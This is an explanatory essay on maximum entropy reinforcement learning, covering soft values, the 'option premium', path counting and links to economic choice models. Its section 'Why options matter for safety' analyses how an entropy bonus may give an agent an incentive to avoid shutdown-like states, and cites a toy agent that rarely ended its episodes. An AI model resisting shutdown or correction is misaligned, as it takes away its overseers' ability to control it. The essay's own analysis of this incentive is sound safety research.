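# Why maximum entropy agents prefer states that keep options open, and what this means for power-seeking

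## What does an agent maximize when entropy is added to its reward?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and looks for the behaviour that brings the most reward over time. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness, so the agent collects reward while keeping its behaviour as random as the task allows. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) places it in a family of methods from physics, statistics and machine learning that all optimize something resembling a free energy. Engineers adopted it mostly because it helps an agent explore and makes learned behaviour more robust.

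The entropy bonus also gives the agent a reason to reach states where it can act randomly while giving up little of its original reward.

### States, policies and values

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Later rewards count for less because a reward k steps away is multiplied by gamma^k, where gamma is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

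A policy, pi(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value at a state, as Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Soft Q(λ)*, define it, is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent starts there and follows the policy. The Q-value of an action is the same sum when the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. For the policy that collects the most reward, the two satisfy the Bellman equations:

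V_hard(s) = max over a of Q_hard(s,a)

Q_hard(s,a) = r(s,a) + gamma · E[V_hard(s')]

These are the hard values. They contain reward and nothing else.

Suppose a cleaning robot stands at a junction and can dock or walk on. Docking gives a reward of 1, and the dock is an absorbing state, meaning the robot can never leave it. Walking on gives no immediate reward and leads to a room with three doors. Two doors give a reward of 1, the third gives 0, and the episode ends whichever door the robot takes. The room has a hard value of 1, so with gamma at 0.9, walking on is worth 0.9 and docking is worth 1. A robot that maximizes reward therefore docks every time.

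### Entropy and the soft Bellman equation

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. For a distribution p over actions it is

H(p) = −Σ_a p(a) log p(a)

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when the agent always picks the same action, log 2 (about 0.69) when it picks between two actions with equal probability, and log 10 (about 2.30) when it picks among ten. Unequal probabilities lower the entropy, so two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 give only about 0.33. When actions form a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum and the entropy can be negative, which matters in some of the robotics experiments.

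The maximum entropy objective adds this quantity to the reward at every step. In the discounted form that Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, use, the agent maximizes

J(pi) = E[ Σ_t gamma^t ( r(s_t, a_t) + alpha · H(pi(·|s_t)) ) ]

The number alpha is the temperature, the weight on entropy relative to reward. Its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the best-known algorithm of this type, points out that dividing every reward by alpha has the same effect as setting the temperature to alpha. An alpha of 0.5 is therefore large when rewards are around 0.1 and negligible when they are around 100.

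What does the best policy look like? Take the Q-values at one state as given. The agent must pick a distribution p over actions that maximizes Σ_a p(a) Q(s,a) + alpha · H(p). Write Z for Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/alpha), and b for the distribution that gives each action the probability exp(Q(s,a)/alpha)/Z. A line of algebra turns the quantity to be maximized into

alpha · log Z − alpha · KL(p || b)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/b(a)). It measures how far p lies from b; it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The agent therefore does best by choosing p = b, and what it then gets is alpha · log Z. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give this argument for a single decision, in a slightly more general form, and then extend it to whole MDPs. The result is the soft Bellman equation together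 with the policy that goes with it:

V(s) = alpha · log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/alpha)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + gamma · E[V(s')]

pi(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/alpha)

V is now the soft value, the best achievable expected discounted sum of reward plus alpha times entropy. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) shows that repeatedly applying the first two lines to a rough guess converges to the solution. Equally good actions get equal probability, and every action keeps some probability as long as alpha is above zero. The soft Q-value leaves out the entropy of the agent's current choice, because the action is already settled, but includes the entropy of every later choice.

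In the robot example, with the same rewards and alpha set to 0.5, the soft value of the room is 0.5 · log(e² + e² + 1), or about 1.38, although no door gives a reward above 1. About 0.94 of this is expected reward, which is below 1 because the robot now sometimes takes the bad door. The other 0.44 comes from entropy. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the entropy part the option premium, and it would be larger with more good doors. After one step of discounting, walking on has a value of 1.24, compared with 1 for docking, so the robot walks on about 62% of the time.

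As alpha shrinks, the hard maximum comes back. The sum inside the logarithm is at least as large as its largest term and at most n times as large, where n is the number of actions, so

max Q ≤ alpha · log Σ_a exp(Q/alpha) ≤ max Q + alpha · log n

The gap closes as alpha goes to zero. The room's soft value falls from 1.38 at alpha = 0.5 to 1.07 at 0.1 and 1.007 at 0.01. Pitis also bounds the reward lost over the whole future by alpha · log n/(1 − gamma), which also goes to zero.

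As alpha falls to zero, the values converge to the hard ones, but entropy still breaks ties. Suppose docking gave a reward of 0.9, exactly what walking on is worth in reward. The extra value entropy gives the room shrinks in proportion to alpha, but the policy divides every value by alpha, so the effect on the odds remains. In the limit, the robot walks on about 65% of the time rather than 50%. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that, in finite MDPs, the vanishing-temperature limit picks the reward-optimal policy with the smallest regularization penalty.

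### Four things called "soft"

Researchers use "soft" and "entropy-regularized" for several different formulations. Most of them give the same policy for a single decision with nothing after it. When more decisions follow, the policies differ depending on whether the agent gains anything by reaching a state where it can act randomly.

The objective above is an **entropy reward**, meaning that entropy counts as reward at every future step, so it enters the Q-values and changes which states the agent prefers.

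**One-step entropy regularization** uses entropy only when it updates the policy at the current state. The Q-values contain reward alone:

pi(·|s) = the p that maximizes Σ_a p(a) Q_pi(s,a) + alpha · H(p)

Q_pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + gamma · E[ Σ_a' pi(a'|s') Q_pi(s',a') ]

The agent acts randomly, and its values account for the reward it will lose through later randomness, but they include no bonus for that randomness. Many standard policy gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy directly to increase reward, work this way. Schulman and colleagues call this the "naive" version because it ignores how the current action affects later entropy, and they call the entropy reward the "proper" version. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) makes the same distinction, using the names entropy cost and entropy reward.

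Despite its name, the proper version is not clearly better in practice. Schulman and colleagues found it equal or possibly better on a handful of Atari games. On a much larger set of simulated control tasks, Yu and colleagues found that removing entropy from the values, while keeping it in the policy update, gave comparable or better performance and robustness. This evidence suggests that a designer who wants randomness during training does not generally have to accept an agent that values future randomness.

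**Boltzmann choice over hard values** first solves the ordinary reward problem and then adds noise to the choice:

pi(a|s) = exp(Q_hard(s,a)/alpha) / Σ_a' exp(Q_hard(s,a')/alpha)

The policy formula for Boltzmann exploration looks identical to the maximum entropy one, but it uses Q_hard, which assumes that the agent will act perfectly from the next step on, even though it won't. Haarnoja and colleagues stressed in their 2017 paper that an agent using Boltzmann exploration greedily maximizes entropy at the current step and doesn't try to reach states with high entropy later. In the tied version of the robot example, such a robot walks on exactly half the time at any temperature. Jhaveri and colleagues study a closely related method, in which the agent computes its values at a low temperature and acts at a higher one. With a uniform reference policy, as both temperatures fall to zero in the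 right proportion, the agent ends up choosing evenly among all the optimal actions, regardless of what follows them.

A **KL-regularized objective** replaces the bonus for entropy with a charge for departing from a reference policy pi_0, some default distribution over actions:

J(pi) = E[ Σ_t gamma^t ( r(s_t, a_t) − alpha · KL(pi(·|s_t) || pi_0(·|s_t)) ) ]

V(s) = alpha · log Σ_a pi_0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/alpha)

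pi(a|s) = pi_0(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/alpha)

The Q-values again equal the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so they include future penalties. Actions that the reference policy never takes keep zero probability, however good they are. This objective is used to train language models on human feedback, where the reference policy is usually an earlier version of the model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives the entropy-only counterpart for that setting, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action.

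People often call KL regularization with a uniform reference policy maximum entropy learning, as Mahajan and Seymour do, and the two are equivalent if every state has the same actions and the process never stops. With n actions, the divergence from uniform is log n − H(pi), so the two objectives differ by alpha · log n per step. Under those conditions, the difference is a constant that doesn't affect which policy is optimal. If episodes can end, the total difference depends on how long they last, so it can change the optimal policy. In Atari experiments with soft Q-learning, Schulman and colleagues found that the constant made a large difference to performance, which they attributed to a positive constant in the reward encouraging longer episodes.

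The robot at the junction shows how much the four can differ. Docking is worth 1 in every row of the table, and alpha is 0.5 in every row except the first.

| What the robot does | Value of walking on | Probability of walking on |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes reward only | 0.90 | 0% |
| Entropy reward | 1.24 | 62% |
| One-step entropy regularization | 0.84 | 42% |
| Boltzmann choice over hard values | 0.90 | 45% |
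| KL-regularized, uniform reference policy | 0.75 | 38% |

Walking on is worth more than docking only under the entropy reward. In the other soft versions, the robot still values the dock more and walks on because its choice is noisy. The KL-regularized robot values the room least of all, because avoiding the bad door means departing from the uniform reference policy. The exact percentages depend on the numbers chosen, and a different reference policy would change the last row.

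### Why options matter for safety

People who deploy an AI system need to be able to correct it, retrain it or switch it off. For the agent, being switched off resembles the dock, a state with no further choices. An agent that gains from keeping its future open may therefore have a reason to resist, even if nobody gave it a goal that mentions survival and even if the reward is no better elsewhere. This concern predates maximum entropy methods and doesn't depend on them. Theorems about a measure called POWER raise a similar one for agents that maximize reward alone. But the entropy reward seems to write the incentive directly into the objective. Yu and colleagues showed this on a very small scale with an agent that moved along a chain of five nodes, lost 0.05 of reward for every step, and could end the episode only by reaching the far end. With alpha fixed at 0.2, the entropy bonus was worth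 about 0.14 a step at the start of training, more than the penalty, and the agent hardly ever finished. The result shows that the incentive can govern what a trained agent does, although nobody was trying to switch that agent off, and a five-node chain is a long way from a capable system that understands what a shutdown command is.

Softness could also weaken an agent's tendency to keep its options open and avoid being stopped, because randomness makes an agent less reliable at whatever it is doing, including staying out of the dock. If the dock's reward had been 0.8, a pure reward maximizer would have walked on every time, while each soft robot would have docked at least occasionally. So it is unclear whether softness strengthens or weakens this tendency overall.

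## Why does a state's soft value grow with the number of good actions?

At a temperature of 0.5, the robot's room with three doors had a soft value of about 1.38, although no door gave a reward above 1. The soft value adds up the exponentials of all the Q-values before taking a logarithm, so a second good action raises the soft value even if that action is no better than the first.

The simplest case is a state with N actions that all have the same soft Q-value, q. Then

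V = alpha · log( N · exp(q/alpha) ) = q + alpha · log N

When a state has N equally good actions, each worth q, the agent picks each with probability 1/N. This choice has an entropy of log N, so the state's soft value is q + alpha · log N. Its hard value is q for any N. Each doubling of N adds alpha · log 2, or about 0.69 alpha, to the soft value, so going from one action to two adds as much as going from 500 to 1,000. The tenth action adds only about 0.11 alpha.

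With |A| actions, a state's soft value reaches its upper bound, max Q + alpha · log |A|, only if all of them have the same Q-value. It falls towards its lower bound, max Q, as the other actions get worse relative to the best one, so having many actions adds very little if only one of them is good.

### Which actions are good enough to count

To see how much an inferior action adds, write d(a) for the amount by which action a falls short of the best one. The soft value is then

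V = max Q + alpha · log Σ_a exp(−d(a)/alpha)

The sum is an effective number of actions. The best action counts as 1, and every other action counts as a fraction that depends on how far its value falls below the best action's, in units of alpha.

| Shortfall of the second action | What it counts as | What it adds to V if there are only two actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 alpha |
| alpha | 0.37 | 0.31 alpha |
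| 2 alpha | 0.14 | 0.13 alpha |
| 3 alpha | 0.05 | 0.05 alpha |
| 5 alpha | 0.007 | 0.007 alpha |

Suppose a state has three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and alpha is 0.1. If the best action counts as 1, the second counts as 0.37 because it falls short by exactly alpha, and the third counts as 0.00005 because it falls short by ten times alpha. The soft value is about 1.031, and nearly all of the 0.031 above the best action's value comes from the second action. The option premium is larger, about 0.058, because the agent takes the second action 27% of the time, which gives up about 0.027 of expected value.

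An action is therefore near-optimal if its value is within roughly alpha of the best action's, so the same action can be near-optimal at one temperature but not at another. With alpha at 1, the three actions would count as 1, 0.90 and 0.37, and the soft value would be 1.82. There is no sharp cut-off. An action that falls short by 5 alpha adds little alone, but 148 of them count as much as one more action tied with the best, so a very large set of mediocre actions can still raise the soft value noticeably.

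### What an agent loses when an action disappears

The same formula gives the price of a restriction. The soft value is alpha · log Z, where Z is the sum of exp(Q/alpha) over the available actions, and each action contributes a share of Z equal to its probability. Removing action a leaves (1 − pi(a|s)) · Z, so the soft value falls by

−alpha · log(1 − pi(a|s))

if the other Q-values stay as they were. Pitis derives this relation and its counterpart for small changes: a slight rise in one action's Q-value raises the soft value by that rise times the action's probability. Losing an action that the agent takes 1% of the time costs about 0.01 alpha. Losing one that it takes half the time costs 0.69 alpha, and losing one that it takes 99% of the time costs 4.6 alpha. In the example with three actions, the agent loses 0.131 with the best action, 0.031 with the second and about 0.000003 with the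 third.

If several actions disappear together, the formula uses their total probability. Removing an action hurts a pure reward maximizer only if that action was better than all the others, whereas an agent with an entropy reward loses a little, in proportion to alpha, whenever any action it might have taken is removed.

### One better action against eight worse ones

More actions can outweigh a better action. As an illustration, let an agent choose between two states, with no reward for the move itself and no discounting. The first state has one action, worth 1. The second has eight actions, each worth 0.5. Their soft values are 1 and 0.5 + alpha · log 8, which are equal when

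alpha = 0.5 / log 8 ≈ 0.24

The agent prefers the better action below that temperature and the eight worse ones above it. The last column of the table below shows the behaviour of an agent that makes a Boltzmann choice over hard values. This agent is just as noisy but does not value later entropy.

| alpha | Soft value of the state with eight actions | Chance of choosing it, entropy reward | Chance of choosing it, Boltzmann choice over hard values |
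|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 5% | 0.7% |
| 0.24 | 1.00 | 50% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 75% | 27% |
| 2 | 4.66 | 86% | 44% |

As the temperature rises, the agent that only chooses noisily approaches an even split between the two states and never goes past it, while the agent with the entropy reward approaches an 8/9 chance of choosing the state with more actions.

If each action in one state is worth d less than each action in another, the first state needs exp(d/alpha) times as many actions to have the same soft value, where alpha is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, a state would need about 148 actions worth 0.5 each to match a state with a single action worth 1. At low temperatures, then, extra actions make up for lower reward only when the difference in reward is small or the difference in the number of actions is very large.

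### From actions to whole futures

An action that leads to a state with many good actions inherits part of that state's value, and this continues backwards through the problem. In one type of problem the result is an exact count. Suppose that each action leads to one known next state, that nothing discounts the future, and that every path ends after a finite number of steps. Write z(s) for exp(V(s)/alpha). The soft Bellman equation becomes

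z(s) = Σ_a exp(r(s,a)/alpha) · z(s')

with z equal to 1 once the path has ended. Substituting the equation into itself step after step, until only complete paths remain, gives

V(s) = alpha · log Σ_paths exp(return/alpha)

where the return is the sum of the rewards along a path. A complete path now plays the part that a single action played before, so N paths with the same return R give a soft value of R + alpha · log N. The agent follows any particular path with probability proportional to exp(return/alpha), as Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, set out. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reaches the same distribution by a different route. He attaches to every step a yes-or-no variable for whether the step was optimal, gives "yes" the probability exp(reward), and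 works out how likely each path is if the answer was "yes" throughout.

When all rewards are zero, the soft value is alpha times the logarithm of the number of paths, and all paths are equally likely. This is because, when only the agent's own choices are random, the entropies of its successive choices add up to the entropy of the whole path, which is highest when every path has the same probability.

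Suppose a maximum entropy agent must pick one of two branches, with no reward anywhere. The first branch has two actions at each of three steps, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. The second has one action at each of the first two steps and twelve at the third, which makes 12 paths. The agent is equally likely to take any of the 20 paths, so it picks the second branch with probability 12/20 = 0.6. This probability is the same at any temperature above zero because there are no rewards to weigh against entropy. The agent prefers the second branch because of the twelve actions at the last step, even though it has no choice in the first two. An agent that considered only the entropy of its first choice after the branch would prefer the first branch, and an agent with one-step entropy regularization would split evenly, since every reward is the same.

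The removal formula also applies to paths. Closing the second branch removes paths with a total probability of 0.6, which lowers the soft value by −alpha · log 0.4, or about 0.92 alpha.

Researchers who generate molecules by computer treat path counting as a fault to correct. They want a program that adds fragments one at a time and produces each molecule with a frequency that depends only on its quality. A maximum entropy agent instead spreads its probability over ways of building molecules, and some molecules can be built in more ways than others. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) gives the general rule that the agent reaches an outcome with probability proportional to its quality multiplied by the number of paths that lead to it. Deleu and colleagues use a small example with three molecules, one of which the program can build in two different orders. If all three were equally good, the agent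 would produce that molecule half the time instead of a third of the time.

Deleu and colleagues prove that a designer can remove the bias towards outcomes with many routes by changing the reward, at least in a deterministic problem with known predecessors. For each state, the designer picks a probability distribution over the states that could have come just before it, and adds alpha times the logarithm of those probabilities to the reward along the path. If a molecule has two possible predecessors with probability 1/2 each, both paths to it lose alpha · log 2, so together they count as one path. The correction does not remove the pull towards branches with many different outcomes. In the two-branch example, if every path ends somewhere different, each outcome has only one route, so the correction changes nothing and the agent still picks the second branch 60% of the time.

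### Long futures and the maximal entropy random walk

If the process never ends, the number of paths is infinite, but its rate of growth is still well defined. Take a problem with no rewards and put the available moves into an adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever an action leads from one state to another and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the matrix by itself n times counts the paths of n steps between any two states. Burda, Duda and colleagues (2010), in *The various facets of random walk entropy*, review what follows for networks where every link runs both ways. Provided that the network is connected and the walker doesn't alternate forever between two halves of it, each additional step eventually multiplies the number of paths by the same factor from every starting point. That factor, lambda, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. The soft value over the next n steps is then approximately

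V_n(s) ≈ alpha · ( n · log lambda + log psi(s) ) + a constant

where psi(s) is the entry for state s in the eigenvector that belongs to lambda. The first term is the same everywhere, so an agent with a long horizon ranks states by psi. A state has a high psi if its neighbours have a high psi, and so it depends on the whole network.

The corresponding policy moves from s to a neighbour s' with probability psi(s')/(lambda · psi(s)). Burda and colleagues call this process the maximal entropy random walk and trace the idea back to Claude Shannon and William Parry. An ordinary random walk maximizes the entropy of each step by picking every neighbour with equal probability. The maximal entropy random walk maximizes the entropy of the whole path, which sometimes requires a less random choice at a particular step. *Generalized optimal paths and weight distributions revealed through the large deviations*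 (2020) applies the same construction to networks with one-way links, which are closer to most decision problems because many actions are irreversible. The entropy rate is again log lambda, the highest possible.

On small networks, the ordinary walker and the maximal entropy walker barely differ. One of Burda and colleagues' examples is a square with one diagonal, so two corners have three neighbours and two have two. The ordinary walker spends 60% of its time at the corners with three neighbours, and by Burda and colleagues' formula the maximal entropy walker spends about 62% there. From one of these corners, the maximal entropy walker crosses the diagonal 39% of the time, compared with 33% for the ordinary walker.

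Burda and colleagues also studied large regular lattices with a small fraction of links missing at random. The ordinary walker still visits each point in proportion to its number of neighbours, so it spreads over the whole lattice. The maximal entropy walker eventually settles in the largest roughly spherical region with no missing links, even when the fraction of missing links is arbitrarily small. This is an extreme case, because the walker has no reward and an unlimited horizon, but it shows that tiny differences in local options can determine where such an agent spends nearly all its time.

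One-way moves strengthen the effect. If an agent must choose between two regions it can never leave, one with two actions in every state and the other with three, then over ten steps there are 1,024 paths in the first and 59,049 in the second. So the agent enters the first only 1.7% of the time. Over twenty steps, that falls to 0.03%.

Rewards enter the same calculation as a weight of exp(r/alpha) on each matrix entry, so an action with negative reward counts as a fraction of an action. In *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory*, Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2021) analyze agents that are penalized for departing from a reference policy. They prove that the long-run soft value per step is alpha times the logarithm of the weighted matrix's largest eigenvalue, and check the result against direct computation in simulated mazes. As the temperature fell, their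 agent stopped wandering and kept to the shortest path to the goal.

### How discounting changes the count

Most reinforcement learning discounts the future, and then the agent no longer counts paths exactly. With a discount factor of gamma, the equation for z becomes

z(s) = Σ_a exp(r(s,a)/alpha) · z(s')^gamma

The exponent shrinks the contribution of later choices more with each further step. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) uses an iteration of this form to solve for agents whose only reward is entropy.

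The timing of the options now matters. In the example with 8 and 12 paths, a gamma of 0.9 makes the first branch's 8 paths equivalent to 6.5 and the second's 12 equivalent to 7.5. The agent still prefers the second branch, but picks it only 53% of the time. With a gamma of 0.8, the equivalents are 5.4 and 4.9, and the agent picks the first branch slightly more often. The preference switches at a gamma of about 0.84, because the first branch offers its choices earlier.

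Discounting also limits how much an endless supply of options can be worth. If the agent will have k equally good actions at every step forever, the entropy of those choices is worth alpha · log k/(1 − gamma). In the example of the two regions that the agent can never leave, with a gamma of 0.9 it enters the region with fewer options about 2.5% of the time, however long the process runs. Without discounting, this probability would approach zero as the process got longer. A discount factor close to 1 makes options in the distant future count almost fully, so an agent designed to plan far ahead prefers them more strongly.

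### Luck is not an option

The soft Bellman equation sums over the agent's actions inside the logarithm but averages over chance outcomes outside it, so it treats the agent's own randomness differently from randomness in the world.

Suppose one state has eight actions that lead to eight different places, and another has a single action that leads to one of those places at random, with equal probability. If nothing of value follows in any of them, the first state has a soft value of alpha · log 8 and the second has a soft value of zero. The agent's path is equally unpredictable in both cases, but its policy has entropy only in the first.

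Chance also changes how the agent values the options that follow. Without discounting, an action that leads with equal probability to a state with 100 paths or a state with one is worth 0.5 · alpha · log 100, because the agent averages outside the logarithm. This is the same value as a state with 10 paths for certain, so the agent would rather have 11 paths for certain, even though the gamble leads to 50.5 paths on average. In effect, the agent takes a geometric mean of path counts over chance outcomes and a sum over its own actions, so a risk of having almost no options greatly lowers an action's value.

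If the average over chance were taken inside the logarithm, the gamble would count as 50.5 paths and the agent would take it. Solving Levine's inference problem exactly has this effect when outcomes are uncertain. He warns that the resulting agent is optimistic and seeks risk, because one very good outcome dominates the calculation even when likelier outcomes are terrible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the error to assuming that everything went well, which also shifts the agent's beliefs about the world towards lucky transitions. Levine corrects this by holding the world's probabilities fixed and optimizing only the policy, which restores the soft Bellman equation. Arriojas and colleagues' main solution lets the transition probabilities change along with the policy, so it matches the ordinary problem only when the world is deterministic.

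### When the preference vanishes

There is an important case in which an agent with an entropy reward has no preference between states at all. Suppose that every state has the same k actions, all rewards are zero, and the process never ends. Try the same soft value V for every state. All actions then have the same Q-value, gamma · V, and the soft Bellman equation reduces to

V = alpha · log k + gamma · V

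which gives V = alpha · log k/(1 − gamma) everywhere. With gamma below 1 the equation has only one solution, so this is the answer, and the agent picks its actions uniformly at random forever. The argument never mentions where the actions lead, so it holds for any layout of the environment, including one with chance outcomes.

The random-walk results agree with this. Burda and colleagues show that the ordinary and maximal entropy walks are identical on networks where every point has the same number of neighbours, however complicated the connections are. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that their agents simply perform a random walk in open, symmetrical space.

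Many simulated environments offer the same number of actions in every state. In a typical grid world, an agent can press up, down, left or right in every square, and pressing towards a wall leaves it where it was. With no reward except entropy and no ending, a corner is worth as much as the middle of the grid. A sealed cell in which all four actions do nothing is worth the same, because the agent can choose among them just as randomly. Whoever defines the action set decides whether actions with identical effects count separately. So the entropy reward by itself doesn't make an agent seek freedom of movement, influence over its surroundings or access to many places.

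The agent prefers one state to another only if the number of good actions differs between them. Some states may have more available actions than others, as in the examples with branches. The process may end in some states, which cuts off all later entropy. Or rewards may make some available actions bad, which is probably the usual source of the preference in robotics, since a robot has the same motors in every state.

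Suppose a robot can stay forever on an open floor, where all four of its actions give a reward of 0, or forever on a ledge, where one action gives 0 and the other three give -1. With alpha at 0.1 and gamma at 0.9, the floor has a soft value of about 1.39 and the ledge about 0.0001. A reward maximizer is indifferent between them, because on the ledge it would always choose the action with reward 0. The agent with the entropy reward strongly prefers the floor, where it can act at random without losing reward.

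## Why would an agent value being able to choose?

The robot that prefers the open floor to the ledge already knows every reward, so it has nothing to learn there. This rules out economists' standard explanation for why someone would give something up to keep options open, which is that they might learn something before they have to choose.

### Keeping options open in order to learn

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies agents who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. Such an agent has a preference for flexibility if it considers every set at least as good as each of its subsets. It may also strictly prefer the union of two sets to either one alone. An agent that knew what it would want later could not have this strict preference, because one of the two sets would already contain its favorite option from the union.

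Uncertainty about future tastes explains the preference. Sadowski writes Kreps's formula for the value of a set A as

V(A) = Σ_s mu(s) · max over x in A of u_s(x)

where s is a taste the agent might turn out to have, mu(s) is the weight on that taste and u_s(x) is how good option x would then be. The maximum stands inside the sum because the agent discovers its taste before it picks.

Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel to one of two doors, each equally likely to be the right one, and can read the address only at the end of the corridor it takes. If a correct delivery is worth 1, a corridor to one door is worth 0.5 on average and a corridor to both is worth 1. If the robot could read the address before setting off, it could pick a corridor that leads to the right door, and the extra door would add nothing.

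*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) showed that, in a richer setting than Kreps's, an agent's preferences over sets of options essentially determine which future tastes it acts as if it expects. Ahn and Sarver (2013) connected these preferences with the random choices people make later, and characterized when an agent correctly anticipates what it will choose.

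An agent that maximizes reward alone also values being able to choose. Its hard values are averages over what it might observe, calculated as if it will take the best action afterwards, so it will give up some immediate reward to keep options open whenever it expects useful information. The option premium remains even when the agent has nothing left to learn. In the room with three doors, the robot knew the reward behind each door, and at a temperature of 0.5 the premium was still 0.44.

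### Random shocks that make extra options useful

Ordinary maximization can produce the soft value if we add a particular kind of uncertainty. Suppose that each time the agent reaches a state, every action's value receives an independent random shock. The agent sees all the shocks, then takes the action with the highest sum of value and shock. The shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a long upper tail, so a shock is at most x with probability exp(−exp(−x/alpha)).

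The best total is at most x only if every action's total is. Multiplying the probabilities gives

exp( −exp(−x/alpha) · Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/alpha) ) = exp( −exp(−(x − V(s))/alpha) )

where V(s) is the soft value. So the best total also follows a Gumbel distribution, moved up by V(s). The mean of the original distribution is about 0.577 alpha, which gives

E[ max over a of (Q(s,a) + shock) ] = V(s) + 0.577 · alpha

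If the shocks are shifted to have a mean of zero, the expected maximum equals the soft value. The probability that an action has the highest value once its shock is added is also its Boltzmann probability, so to anyone who can't see the shocks, this agent behaves like a maximum entropy agent.

The option premium is the average shock on the action the agent takes. In the room with three doors, the shock averages about 0.38 when the robot takes a good door and about 1.38 when it takes the bad door, which happens only 6% of the time. Weighting these by how often each happens gives a premium of 0.44.

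Economists used this model long before reinforcement learning researchers adopted the soft Bellman equation. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher checked an engine's mileage and decided whether to replace the engine. In such models, the shocks stand for whatever the decision maker can see and the researcher can't, which here might include an odd noise or an available mechanic. The textbook chapter *Dynamic Discrete Choice* sets out the two equations, in which the value of the future is the log-sum plus the constant 0.577.

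An extra option has ordinary instrumental value for Zurcher because in some months it will be the best one. The same justification applies to a maximum entropy agent only if its environment contains such shocks, which would have to be new at every step, independent across actions and hidden until the moment of choice. The three-door room has no such shocks, so the option premium never turns into reward.

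The value of extra options also depends on how the shocks are distributed. With N equally good actions, Gumbel shocks add alpha · log N to the value, which grows without limit as N increases. If the shocks were spread evenly between −1 and 1, their expected maximum would add (N − 1)/(N + 1), which is 0.33 for two actions, 0.8 for nine, and always less than 1. An agent facing bounded shocks would therefore soon gain little from further options.

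### Choice aversion

Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, questioned whether people really welcome every additional option. In the standard economic model, dynamic logit, they always do, since each new item brings another chance of a good shock and has no downside. But people with limited attention may take a bad option by mistake, or find it tiring to compare many. Fudenberg and Strzalecki therefore subtracted a charge for the size of the menu. Their model fixes the temperature at 1; with a general temperature, a state with N actions is worth

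V(s) = alpha · log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/alpha) − kappa · alpha · log N

where kappa measures choice aversion. When kappa is 0, this is the ordinary soft value. When it is 1, an agent with one option is indifferent to getting a second that is just as good, and dislikes getting one that is worse.

The table applies the formula to the robot at the junction, with alpha at 0.5, a dock worth 1 and three doors in the room. The middle column comes from a general condition that Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove.

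| kappa | An agent with one option wants a second if it would take it more than | Probability that the robot walks on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% of the time | 62% |
| 0.5 | 29% of the time | 50% |
| 1 | 50% of the time | 38% |
| 2 | 75% of the time | 18% |

When kappa is 1, the robot behaves exactly like the KL-regularized robot with a uniform reference policy. Fudenberg and Strzalecki interpret this case as a model of attention in which choosing carefully takes effort and choosing at random takes none.

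All these agents make identical choices in a single decision with nothing after it. Kappa affects behavior only when an agent's choice determines what options it will have later. In one of Fudenberg and Strzalecki's examples, a reader can subscribe to a magazine or decide about each issue separately. Leaving price aside, a reader who would skip 10% of the issues is more likely than not to subscribe if kappa is above 0.15. For a reader who would skip 30%, the threshold is about 0.51, because that reader would use the option to skip more often.

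Fudenberg and Strzalecki's results on timing show that the option premium is very different from Kreps's motive. Suppose an agent must choose which of eight equally good rooms to be in ten steps from now, and can commit to a room today or wait. An agent that expected to learn something about the rooms would wait. A maximum entropy agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would rather commit today, because choosing now brings an entropy bonus of 2.08 alpha, while choosing in ten steps brings one worth only 0.73 alpha today. They prove that an agent with a kappa of 0 always weakly prefers the early decision, and that an agent with a kappa of 1 or more prefers the late one. So "keeping options open" is a slightly misleading description of a maximum entropy agent, because it values making choices and will close off options early if that lets it choose sooner.

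The right value of kappa for people is an open question. Fudenberg and Strzalecki write that they would sometimes prefer one great option alone to the same option with several awful ones, and that they know of no data on how common different attitudes to menu size and timing are.

### Axioms that lead to the entropy bonus

Pitis asks what an agent would have to believe about choice for the soft Bellman equation to be correct. The Independence axiom of expected utility theory is an obstacle because it implies that a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. If an agent's own random choice is a lottery, then a state with two actions worth 1 each is itself worth 1, and adding an entropy bonus is a mistake.

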